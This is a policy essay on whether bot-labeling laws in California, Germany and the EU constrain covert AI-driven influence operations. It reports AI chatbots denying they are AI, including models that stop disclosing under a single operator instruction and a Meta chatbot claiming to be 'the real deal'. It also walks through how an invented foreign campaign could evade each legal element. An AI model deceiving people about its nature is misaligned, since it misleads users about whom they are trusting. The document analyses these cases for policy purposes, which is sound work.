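# Can mandatory bot labeling constrain covert AI-driven influence operations?

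## Bots, covert influence operations and what a label reveals

A bot label is a visible statement that an online account, or the other party in a conversation, is automated. It doesn't identify the operator (the person or organization running the account or campaign) or the operator's purpose. Laws in California, Germany and the European Union require such labels in some settings, and several social media platforms have similar rules. The lawyer Jamie Lee Williams, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* (2019), traces bots' bad reputation largely to the thousands of Russian-linked accounts that spread disinformation on Facebook and Twitter before the 2016 United States presidential election. Supporters of labeling hope that readers who can see which accounts are machines will be harder to mislead. But the operators of those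 Russian-linked accounts wanted nobody to know, and a labeling rule depends most on the cooperation of such people.

### Four terms

A bot is an online account for which software produces all or most of the posts and other actions. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces other uses of the word, including web crawlers, chatbots, hijacked computers that send spam, and accounts that people run by hand in a machine-like way. Crawlers, which index pages and never talk to anyone, make up most of the bots in the often repeated figure that bots account for half of all web traffic. @Bot_Hertzberg, a Twitter account that the California senator Bill Hertzberg created to show the need for the state's labeling law, is a bot in the sense used here. Its profile opens with "I AM A BOT", as Renée DiResta noted in an essay that NewsLab reposted. Older bots posted from fixed scripts.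 *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how bots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can write personal replies that fit the conversation, so people can no longer identify them by stilted repetition.

A sockpuppet is a fake persona run by a person, with or without the help of software. In October 2026 OpenAI shut down the accounts of an Iranian network that had invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Between sockpuppets and bots is a wide range of accounts that a person and a program run together, which researchers call cyborgs. Nobody has settled how much automation turns a person's account into a bot. A labeling law has to set a threshold, and an operator can avoid the label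 by having staff do enough of the work by hand to stay below it.

A covert influence operation is an organized effort to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. Such operations may aim to persuade people, stir up those who already hold a belief, or distract (Goldstein et al., *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, 2023). OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covered a Russian example alongside the Iranian one. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators set up a "Social Research Center" that presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The center recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

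Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which, according to its *Security* page, "fake accounts are central". The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, where press investigations described hundreds of paid bloggers posting pro-Russian material under made-up profiles. Meta's definition requires fake accounts because coordination alone is ordinary in politics, where campaigns routinely ask supporters to post together. Meta doesn't rely on the content of posts either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* reports that the company's investigators have seen deceptive campaigns reuse genuine posts to build an audience, and genuine users share memes that an operation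 had made.

### What an operator can hide

An operator can conceal that software is posting, who is behind the account, and that many accounts are acting together. A bot label reveals only that software is posting.

The Russian center shows how little a bot label can reveal. Its employees in Latin America appear to have produced much of its published material themselves, as original research. A reader who knew exactly which sentences a machine wrote would still not have known who was in charge, which was the fact that mattered. The bloggers at the Internet Research Agency also hid their employer and that they were working together, and a bot label would not have applied to any account that a person ran by hand. Even if an operator honestly labeled each of a thousand bots, a reader who came across one would not learn who paid for it or that there were 999 others.

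Coordination may be the most damaging of the three to hide. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, vary their tone and adjust to the replies they get. It argues that the danger comes less from any one message than from the appearance of many independent people agreeing, since people are swayed more by what others seem to think than by evidence. The paper is explicitly part forecast, but *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) had already observed that many of the harms people blame on bots happen only in bulk. Its examples include padding a politician's follower count, pushing a topic onto a trending list and flooding a hashtag until nobody can use it for discussion, all of which labeled bots can do too.

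Bot labels are also easy to confuse with content labels. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, 18 social media platforms have principles on disclosing or labeling AI-generated material. Those rules apply to a picture or text regardless of who posts it, so they cover machine-written text posted by a person but not human-written text posted by a bot. Intent disclosure differs from both kinds of label because it states what an automated speaker is trying to achieve and what instructions it is following.

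### Who has to attach the label

The simplest choice is to put the duty on the operator, as California's statute does. The operator knows for certain whether software runs the account, but is also the only party with a motive to hide it.

A platform has to find out which accounts are bots. It has evidence that outsiders lack, such as IP addresses and sign-in emails. But Gorwa and Guilbeault report that platforms still found detection hard, and that even a little human activity on an account could mislead the best academic methods of the time. Platforms also have a financial reason not to look. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn revenue.

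The duty can also fall on the AI provider, the company that supplies the operator's model. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, OpenAI's usage policies also require disclosure when people interact with an automated system. In an influence operation, however, the provider's customer is often the operator, who already knows that ChatGPT is an AI, while the audience sees the text later, elsewhere and under a false name.

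*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close that gap by having models disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks directly, wherever an operator has installed them. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They put twenty versions of the question "Are you a human?" to six text models, including OpenAI's since superseded GPT-4o, under different background instructions. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the models nearly always said they were AI. Giving them a persona, such as a twenty-year-old called Jane, pushed the disclosure rate below half for most. An explicit order not to admit to being AI pushed it below 1.5 percent for all six. Adding an instruction to disclose helped somewhat, but the rate under the order not to admit it stayed below 25 percent. The researchers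 think better training could fix this. For now, an operator can switch the safeguard off with one sentence, and can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, with no provider monitoring its use.

### Four ways a label might constrain a covert operator

A labeling law constrains an influence operation most directly when the operator complies and attaches the label. Operators abroad can ignore the law of the country they target, but Peterson (2022), in *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics*, reported that two-thirds of the roughly 200 networks Meta had removed by then targeted audiences in their own country. A domestic law could in principle reach these networks, but it is less clear that anyone would enforce it, since in some of these countries the people running fake accounts work for the government.

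A labeling rule can still affect operators who ignore it, through penalties or account removal. An operator's expected loss is roughly the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that follows, and an operator beyond the reach of the courts loses the accounts and the work that went into them. The rule makes enforcement easier because a platform need only establish that software runs an unlabeled account, not who is behind it or why. But most covert bots also pretend to be people, and Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy, for example, already forbids using fake accounts to deceive users about identity. If a platform could have removed the account anyway, the labeling rule gives it a second reason to do so but doesn't increase the operator's expected loss.

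Labels might also make covert bots easier to find, because platforms could rule out the harmless bots that declare themselves. How much this helps depends on how often a platform's detector mistakes people for bots. As a hypothetical example, suppose a platform has 99,000 human users, 900 harmless bots and 100 covert bots, and its detector catches 90 percent of bots but wrongly flags 1 percent of people. It flags 810 harmless bots, 90 covert bots and 990 people, so just under 5 percent of the flagged accounts are covert bots. If all the harmless bots are labeled and the platform skips them, that share rises only to about 8 percent. If the detector instead wrongly flags one person in ten thousand, or about ten people, labeling raises the share from about 10 percent to about 90 percent. A platform could also leave labeled accounts out of its trending lists, which would answer part of Lamo and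 Calo's objection, but only for bots that had declared themselves.

The last way a label could constrain an influence operation is by leading readers to discount what the labeled account tells them. This requires that the operator comply or that the platform find the bot and label it. Readers must also care about the label. In an experiment with a persuasive chatbot, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that an AI label alone did not make the chatbot less persuasive, while disclosing its intent and instructions cut its persuasive effect roughly in half. If the same held for social media posts, which the experiment did not test, an operator could obey a labeling rule and lose very little influence.

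### The case for and the case against

The best argument for mandatory labels is that people need to know whether they are dealing with a person to decide how far to trust what they hear, and an honest operator can tell them in a line of text. Without that information, Gausen and colleagues argue, people share things they should not, rely on bad advice and fall for fraud, while those who know the risk have to treat every stranger with suspicion. A label removes no speech and names nobody. It also doesn't require anyone to rule on what is true, which is why Schroeder and colleagues prefer to police provenance and coordination rather than content. A rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the worst offenders. Williams, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expects California's law to nudge businesses and political campaigns into being open about their bots, and to provide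 a remedy when they are not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people", wanted to go much further. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that identify such systems, and for their makers to be held liable. Marcus has taken up the same cause in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

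Williams objects that people "intent on distorting reality will simply not comply", so the rule would burden everyone else. A loose definition of a bot would catch people who schedule their posts or who dictate them because of a disability. Labeling would also spoil art that depends on doubt about who is speaking. Lamo and Calo give the example of @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts storylines and may or may not be automated. The rule would be hardest on people whom a platform wrongly takes for bots, whether by accident or because an opponent has reported them. To clear themselves they may have to prove who they are, which can be dangerous for a dissident or a survivor of domestic violence. Governments have also made such accusations against critics. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite Vietnam, which pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had criticized the government.

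The harm to anonymity comes mostly from enforcement, when a platform has to act on suspicion that an account is a bot. A disclosure duty that applies only to the operator, defines bots narrowly and requires no takedowns largely avoids this harm, but it also leaves nobody looking for bots that don't disclose themselves. A legislature that wants to catch covert operators has to accept some risk to genuine users, and how much depends on how well anyone can tell the two apart.

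The same three questions apply to any labeling rule. The first is who complied, since a large number of labels proves little if they are all on weather bots and customer service accounts whose owners had nothing to hide. The second is what operators who didn't comply lost in fines, accounts or time spent rebuilding, and whether an older ban on fake accounts would have imposed the same losses. The third is whether people who saw the label believed the message less or behaved differently towards the account.

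## California's bot disclosure law and the attempt to widen it

California's Senate Bill 1001, enacted in 2018, was the first bot labeling law of its kind, so it has the longest record for judging whether mandatory labeling changes what covert operators do. Its supporters had those operators in mind. *Bots* (2018), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of an early draft, cited an Oxford University study of about 19.4 million Twitter posts from the 2016 presidential campaign. The study found that pro-Trump bots had overwhelmed pro-Clinton bots five to one and that highly automated accounts had produced close to 18 percent of all Twitter traffic about the election. The analysis also described Devumi, a company that held at least 3.5 million automated accounts and repeatedly sold them as followers to more than 200,000 customers.

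The March 2018 draft was much tougher than the final law. It covered bots that misled people on any subject. Websites with at least 50 million monthly visitors in the United States would have had to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, decide whether to label or remove the account, and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General. In committee, Hertzberg also agreed to a presumption that anyone running an undisclosed bot intended to mislead, which would have spared prosecutors a hard part of their case. The final law included neither the platform duties nor the presumption. It passed the Assembly 64–14 and the Senate 32–7, according to LegiScan's *Bots* (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 28, 2018, and it took effect on July 1, 2019.

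### What the statute covers

The ban in the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) is one sentence long. It applies to a person who uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California, intending to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, to deceive them about the content of the message in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A prosecutor has to prove each of these elements.

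The law counts an online account as a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of its activity is "not the result of a person", but it doesn't define either phrase. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, the litigator Richard Schwartz gives the example of a customer service account on which an employee takes over after a few automated questions. The account might not count as a bot, even though software sends many of its messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that lobbied Hertzberg for changes, welcomed the wording because it leaves out people who schedule their tweets or set a vacation reply. An earlier definition also depended on whether an account imitated a person. EFF objected that this would have covered parody accounts that people ran by hand and missed automated accounts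 in the name of a fake organization.

The person using the bot can be an individual, a company, a government, or a government agency, and the definition does not exclude foreign ones.

The statute is narrow mainly because of its two intent requirements. The person using the bot must intend for others to take it for a human, and must also be "knowingly deceiving" them about the content of the communication. On a plain reading, the statute doesn't reach a bot that poses as a retired teacher and repeats accurate news stories, or opinions that its operator really holds.

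The deception must also be meant to sell something or influence a vote. Schwartz gives the example of @chp_la, a Twitter account that posted automated alerts about California Highway Patrol activity. Even if its owner had hidden the automation and tried to fool people, the account wouldn't have violated the law, because it wasn't trying to sell anything or sway an election. Much of what influence operations do falls outside the law for the same reason. The Russian-run research center in Latin America wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, and a bot that tried to do the same among Californians would be trying to change their view of a war, not to influence a particular vote.

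A person who discloses a bot isn't liable under this section of the law even if the bot lies about what is on the ballot, though other laws might still apply. The statute requires only that the disclosure be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people, and Schwartz expects the word "bot" in an account's name or biography to be enough. The March draft had specified larger or contrasting type and at least four seconds on screen in a video.

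The statute imposes no duties on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet providers, so the companies best placed to find undisclosed bots don't have to look for them. It defines an "online platform" as a public website or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States for most of the past year. That term appears only in the exemption. The ban itself uses the word "online", which covers any public-facing website or app, so on the text alone, a deceptive bot on a small local forum breaks the law too. EFF and Schwartz, however, both take the threshold to mean that the law applies only to bots on large platforms, and EFF praised the limit for sparing small businesses and community forums.

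### Enforcement

SB 1001 sets no penalty and assigns no one to enforce it. Schwartz thinks a court would not let private citizens sue under it directly, because the California Supreme Court held in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) that a statute creates that right only if the legislature showed that it intended to, and nothing in the bill's history suggests it did. A case would have to rest on another law, and the one usually suggested is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets prosecutors and some private plaintiffs act against unlawful business practices. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) advised clients that the Attorney General could use it to seek court orders and up to $2,500 per violation.

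The Unfair Competition Law fits commercial bots better than political ones. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 2018, it covers any unlawful "business act or practice" and anything the state's false advertising chapter prohibits. The legislature put SB 1001 in a separate chapter, so a prosecutor would apparently have to show that a political campaign's bots were a business practice. The Attorney General, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers can bring cases, but a private person must have lost money or property to sue. A shopper whom a bot tricked into a purchase meets that test, and could probably sue for fraud anyway, but a voter who changed their mind because of a bot does not. Schwartz doubts that the law offers such a voter an adequate remedy.

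The state planned to spend little on enforcement. Schwartz quotes a legislative estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state Department of Justice "tens of thousands of dollars", which he takes to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

Web searches in December 2026 found no public enforcement action or court ruling under SB 1001, more than seven years after it took effect. The searches did not cover court dockets, so an unreported case may exist. Legislative staff don't seem to have known of one either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), which reviewed the law in order to strengthen it, describes the law's terms but mentions no case. Enforcement may pick up, since Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement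 Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). But the plan is a response to the state's recent AI laws, and SB 1001 is older.

Those who obey the law are probably businesses with lawyers, although the empty record could in theory mean that everybody obeys. Before the law took effect, Perkins Coie urged companies to check whether it applied to them. Sampson and Van Eecke, two lawyers at the firm Cooley, write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that people have generally read the reference to sales as covering any customer service bot. The intent requirements suggest a much narrower reading. A cautious company still has good reason to follow the wider one because adding a line of text costs almost nothing, but an operator hiding hundreds of accounts has no use for such advice.

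### An invented foreign campaign

Suppose a foreign government office runs 300 accounts on X that pose as Californians in the months before a vote on a ballot measure to expand a port. A language model drafts every post. An employee reads each draft, changes a few words and publishes it. The profiles mention neither the software nor the office.

The office counts as a person under the statute, and its posts reach people in California online, but it's unclear whether its accounts are bots. Because an employee decides what to publish, the office can argue that each post is the result of a person and that the accounts aren't automated. A prosecutor would reply that software wrote nearly every word. Neither the statute nor any known ruling settles whether the writing or the publishing counts. Even if a court chose the writing, someone would have to prove how much of it the software did, and X's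 records would show only an employee logging in and posting by hand.

If a court found that the accounts were bots, the fake profiles would help the prosecutor show an intent to mislead about artificial identity. The office could still answer that it lied only about its employees' nationality and employer, and that a person was behind every post.

Deception about content is harder to show. Many of the posts link to accurate newspaper stories about the port's rising costs, and others say that the money should go to schools. A post might open with the false claim "I've worked on these docks for twenty years," which a court might accept as deception about content, but the office can tell its employees to leave such lines out. Posts that mention the measure are connected to a vote, but the months of posts about baseball and traffic that built the accounts' following are not.

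The office can also avoid any future liability under SB 1001 by writing "automated account" in all 300 profiles, but the label doesn't tell readers that a foreign government is behind the accounts.

If every element were met and a court treated each post as a separate violation, 300 accounts posting once a day for 30 days would commit 9,000 violations. At $2,500 each, the office would owe up to $22.5 million, but California would have to identify it, bring it before a court and collect. Federal authorities have other means against foreign operators, including criminal charges and sanctions. X could shut the accounts down within hours, but SB 1001 doesn't require it to.

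### AB 410

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced Assembly Bill 410, which would have addressed some of these failures. By then concern had shifted away from elections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025), the main staff analysis, mostly discusses lifelike chatbots and voice bots that people encounter as customers or patients. In one of its examples, a customer service bot from Bland AI agreed during a mock call from a dermatology office not to reveal that it was an AI. The 2025 California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis adds the example of a Meta chatbot with a chef persona. Meta had labeled it as AI, but when a journalist asked whether it was one, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!"

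The final text, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), would have added a disclosure duty that did not depend on intent or on a link to a sale or a vote. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself as a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered later questions about this truthfully, and did not try to mislead people about it. This would have brought California close to the European Union's duty (see the next section). The Attorney General and local public prosecutors would have enforced the bill, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill also deleted the exemption for platforms. Assembly committee staff explained that this would make platforms answerable for bots they used themselves, but the bill did not require them to look for bots used by others.

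Committee amendments narrowed the bill in ways that matter for influence operations. The word "autonomously" exempted bots with some human oversight. The staff compared this with an existing California rule that exempts AI-written messages to patients from a disclaimer if a licensed health worker has read them. That makes sense in a clinic, where the worker takes responsibility for the message. In the port campaign, the employee who approves each draft is part of the deception, yet the exemption would probably have protected the office.

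The new definition also required that a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, and that generative AI produce substantially all of its actions or posts. The 2018 definition has no such condition. An account that runs on a simple script and only follows, likes and reposts uses no generative AI, so it would apparently have stopped being a bot under California law. Devumi's automated followers, which were one of the reasons for the 2018 law, were accounts of this kind.

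A fully automated campaign of AI-written posts would have been easier to prosecute under AB 410 than under SB 1001, because the prosecutor would not have had to prove intent to mislead, deception about content or an aim of influencing votes. Finding the operator and collecting the penalty would have been equally hard under either law.

The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged, in a passage on voice scams against older people, that "Bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". They argued that labels from those who did comply would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. This is the best argument for a rule that its main targets will ignore, and it could be right, especially for someone who doesn't know that software can hold a conversation. But the staff cited no evidence for it, and people might equally learn to expect a label on every bot and so trust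 unlabeled accounts more than before. The experiments on readers described later address this question.

Few legislators objected. LegiScan's *Bots* (2025) records votes of 12–1 in the privacy committee, 77–2 on the Assembly floor on June 3, 2025, and 13–0 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. Microsoft supported the bill. The Assembly committee's staff had noted that disclosing that a bot is artificial was already the industry standard for large language models and customer service bots, so a company like Microsoft had little to lose.

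AB 410 ended in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost the state. On August 18 the committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of bills it sets aside to consider together, and on August 29 it held the bill there. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, reported that the bill had missed its deadline and would carry over into 2026. The bill did not advance again before the two-year session closed.

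The committee published no reason. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *Bots* (2025), cited "potentially significant costs" to the courts from new cases, at about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court. The Department of Justice had told the committee that the bill alone would have no significant impact on the department, though it might ask for more money if many such bills passed. An earlier Assembly estimate, collected in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), put the department's costs at no less than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hired staff to enforce the law, and likely nothing if it chose not to enforce it. The 2018 duty already seems to have gone unenforced.

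### The First Amendment dispute

The 2018 law is narrow partly because civil liberties groups fought for narrow terms. EFF argued that bots often carry the speech of real people "processed through a computer program", and that the Constitution protects that speech. It also raised the objections about art and anonymity described earlier.

EFF was most worried about the 72-hour rule. A platform would have had to guess whether an account was a bot from clues such as mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes, which can mislead. Human review takes time, but deleting the account would have satisfied the law at once, so platforms would have had a strong reason to delete. EFF also expected people to file false reports against their political opponents, as they already did under copyright takedown rules.

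In 2025 EFF argued in a letter of concern about AB 410 that requiring labels on all bots, harmful or not, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both points debatable. Its staff first questioned whose speech was at stake. A scripted program delivers only the message its programmer wrote, so its output is easy to see as that person's speech. The staff recalled that their committee had raised serious constitutional concerns about SB 1001 in 2018, before generative AI became common. A language model, however, produces text that nobody has written or chosen in advance. The staff relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Her opinion suggested that technology can weaken the link between an output and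 a human being's right to speak.

They argued that even where the First Amendment applies, a duty to disclose is a lighter burden than a ban. AB 410 didn't restrict what a bot could talk about, and courts often uphold disclosure rules under a less demanding test. In support, they quoted a ruling from the federal appeals court in New York, which doesn't bind courts in California. On the state's interest, they thought people had a strong claim to know whether they were talking to a machine wherever they might reasonably be mistaken.

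The staff conceded that the first argument has a limit. They quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who think that AI text may well be a conduit for people's ideas when a small group carefully shapes it to express their own views. A political influence campaign fits that description, since its operators choose the message and tune the model to deliver it. The constitutional defense of a labeling law is therefore weaker for a bot that repeats a political line than for a chatbot that improvises with customers. The staff responded by confining the bill to bots without human oversight, which made it easier to defend in court but meant that it did not cover the port campaign's employees.

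Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, also had two objections. The draft described bots as accounts whose posts were not the result of a person "or are the result of generative artificial intelligence", and the group feared that the "or" implied that an AI might count as a person. Wilson agreed to change the definition and to put the duty on the people who use bots. The group's other objection was about anonymity. It argued that people post under false names to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, that whistleblowers depend on this, and that some of these people will eventually use bots. One member had built a harmless bot that tweeted whenever surveillance technology appeared on the agenda of a Bay Area city council or county board. Oakland Privacy preferred the 2018 approach of requiring disclosure only when someone uses a bot to deceive people for money or votes.

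The committee's analysis doesn't directly answer the concern about anonymity, but a bot label doesn't name anyone, and the final bill didn't require platforms to verify anyone's identity. Oakland Privacy withdrew its opposition during the hearing on April 1, 2025, according to CalMatters.

### AB 1130 and paid political posts

When California decided to enforce a newer disclosure rule, it passed a law allowing fines. Since 2023 the state has required people who are paid to post about state and local campaigns to disclose it, but they couldn't be fined for failing to do so until 2026, according to Political Wire's *Newsom Signs Influencer Disclosure Law* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. Before then, the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator, could only ask a court to order the disclosure, and Associated Press' *California lawmakers vote to increase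 transparency over influencers’ paid political posts* (2026) reports that this could take months, long enough for an election to pass.

Assembly Member Marc Berman, who wrote the new law, AB 1130, said he had heard from people in campaigns that some influencers were good about disclosure while others were "a bit fast and loose". This is only an anecdote, but uneven compliance is what one would expect from a duty without a penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1130 on September 19, 2026. The commission can now impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation without first going to court, or refer a case to law enforcement as a possible misdemeanor.

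AB 1130 avoids several problems that make SB 1001 hard to use. It names a regulator that already supervises campaigns, and it sets a penalty large enough to matter to someone who posts for a living. The commission has to show that a campaign committee paid for the post and that the disclaimer was missing, but not how much of the post a machine wrote or what its author intended readers to believe. A payment usually leaves a record with both the committee and the influencer. The disclaimer is also more useful to voters than a bot label, because it tells them that someone paid for the message.

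These advantages depend on a payment from a campaign committee. *California will fine creators $5,000 a post for hidden political ads* (Stan, 2026) reports that this payment triggers the duty, and that someone who posts their own opinions unpaid has no obligation. The office in the port campaign pays its own employees and is not a campaign committee, so AB 1130 would not reach its 300 accounts either.

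## Labeling duties in Germany and the European Union

The sixteen German states jointly regulate online media through the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*) of 2020. The treaty requires operators to label automated posts from accounts that look human, and it requires social networks to ensure that they do. California's legislature cut a similar duty for platforms from its bill. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, splits the duty to disclose between the companies that supply AI systems and the organizations that use them.

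### The German treaty

Section 18(3) sets out the operator's duty, and Gesetze Bayern's *MStV* reproduces the official German text. The duty covers posts and messages that a computer program has created automatically, if the account appears to be meant for a natural person. The operator must put a legible notice next to or before each one, stating that a program controlling the account created and sent it automatically. A line in the account's biography isn't enough, though it would probably satisfy California's law.

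Unlike California's law, the treaty requires no proof of intent or of a link to a sale or a vote. A German authority needs to show only that a post was automated and unlabeled and that the account looked like a person's. The treaty therefore covers a bot that spends a year disparaging Ukraine, even when no election is near.

The appearance test leaves gaps, though. Section 18(3) covers an account in the name of an invented retired teacher, but arguably not one in the name of an invented institute, like the Russian-run research center in Latin America, because nobody would take it for one person's account. Automated likes and follows are hard to describe as posts or messages, so the section probably wouldn't cover a company selling fake followers either.

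The treaty also defines "created" unusually, to include posts that somebody prepared earlier and a program then sends. This suits the older kind of bot, which worked through a stock of ready-made texts. On a plain reading, it also binds a private user who writes a week's posts on Sunday and lets a scheduling tool publish them, the kind of person EFF wanted California to leave alone. An employee who pastes in a language model's text and presses "post" seems to have no duty to label it, since no program controls the account and the prescribed notice would be untrue. The states agreed on the clause before ChatGPT existed, when software was much better at sending posts than at writing them.

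Section 93(4), a single sentence in Gesetze Bayern, requires networks to see to it that operators mark such posts. It sets no deadline or method, and it makes no provision for users whom a network mistakes for bots.

Operators and networks that neglect these duties face fines of up to €500,000 under section 115, also in Gesetze Bayern. The state media authorities, which also supervise private broadcasting, impose the fines. They have six months before an offense lapses, which is short for covert campaigns because investigators may expose them long after they end. The same section shows that German law already requires some operators to disclose more than a bot label would. Anyone who offers online media for more than personal or family purposes must publish a name and address, and political advertising must clearly indicate who is behind it. A covert operator that ignores those rules is unlikely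 to obey the one about automation. The maximum fine for leaving out the name and address is only €50,000, a tenth of the maximum for leaving out the bot notice.

A brief web search in December 2026 found no fine or order under either clause. This is weak evidence, since the authorities may have settled cases without publicity, but there are reasons to expect few. Foreign operators are beyond the authorities' reach. The networks are easier to find because the treaty requires them to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023) that a member state may not impose general duties on online services established in another member state. The case concerned an Austrian law, but it casts doubt on whether section 93(4) can bind Facebook or X, whose European companies are in Ireland.

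### The duties in Article 50

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If an influence operation writes its posts with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the operation is the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how the Commission interprets both roles. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably start from them.

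Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is the provision closest to a bot-labeling rule. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The only exceptions are cases where this is obvious and some law enforcement systems. The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems covered, and it doesn't accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The models that Gausen and colleagues tested would have trouble meeting that standard, since a single instruction was enough to stop them from disclosing that they were AI.

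The Commission goes beyond the article's wording for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings or correspondence for someone. It says an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If an operator's bots did this, readers would learn whom the bots were acting for, which an ordinary bot label does not tell them.

But Article 50(1) doesn't cover every bot. The Commission excludes simple rule-based software, so a scripted bot that must carry a notice in Germany doesn't need one under this article. The Commission also defines interaction as a two-way exchange, which may exclude accounts that post but never reply. Even full compliance may change little, since a label of this type did not make the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment less persuasive. They suggest borrowing from the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which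 requires advertisements to name their sponsors.

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and to make a means of detecting the marks available. A mark might be a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the output, or metadata attached to a file. Readers see nothing unless they run a check. This is the only provider duty that could still have an effect after someone copies a text from ChatGPT and posts it from a fake account, because the platform could look for the mark. The act requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, and the Commission takes robustness to include resistance to deliberate attacks. Text is hard to mark, though, because copying and pasting it leaves the metadata behind, and a thirty-word post has little room for a watermark. The AI Act also doesn't require platforms to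 check for marks. The Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and to help their users detect AI content.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, as well as any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, give news agencies as the typical example of who would have to disclose text. The Commission reads the duty for text more broadly. It counts opinions as well as facts and puts politics first among matters of public interest, so a political post on social media would qualify unless it is too short to convey anything.

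The duty to label text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no such exception. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* extends the term to realistic images of people who could plausibly exist, which suggests that a generated portrait on a fake profile may itself need a label.

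### Dates, fines and regulators

The EU amended the act through the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 without changing the substance of the transparency duties. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that many people had taken it for a blanket delay. The Omnibus granted one extension under Article 50, which gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Article 50 has applied in full only since the beginning of December.

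The guidelines were also late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) fixed the English text on 20 July, but the guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, provides the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

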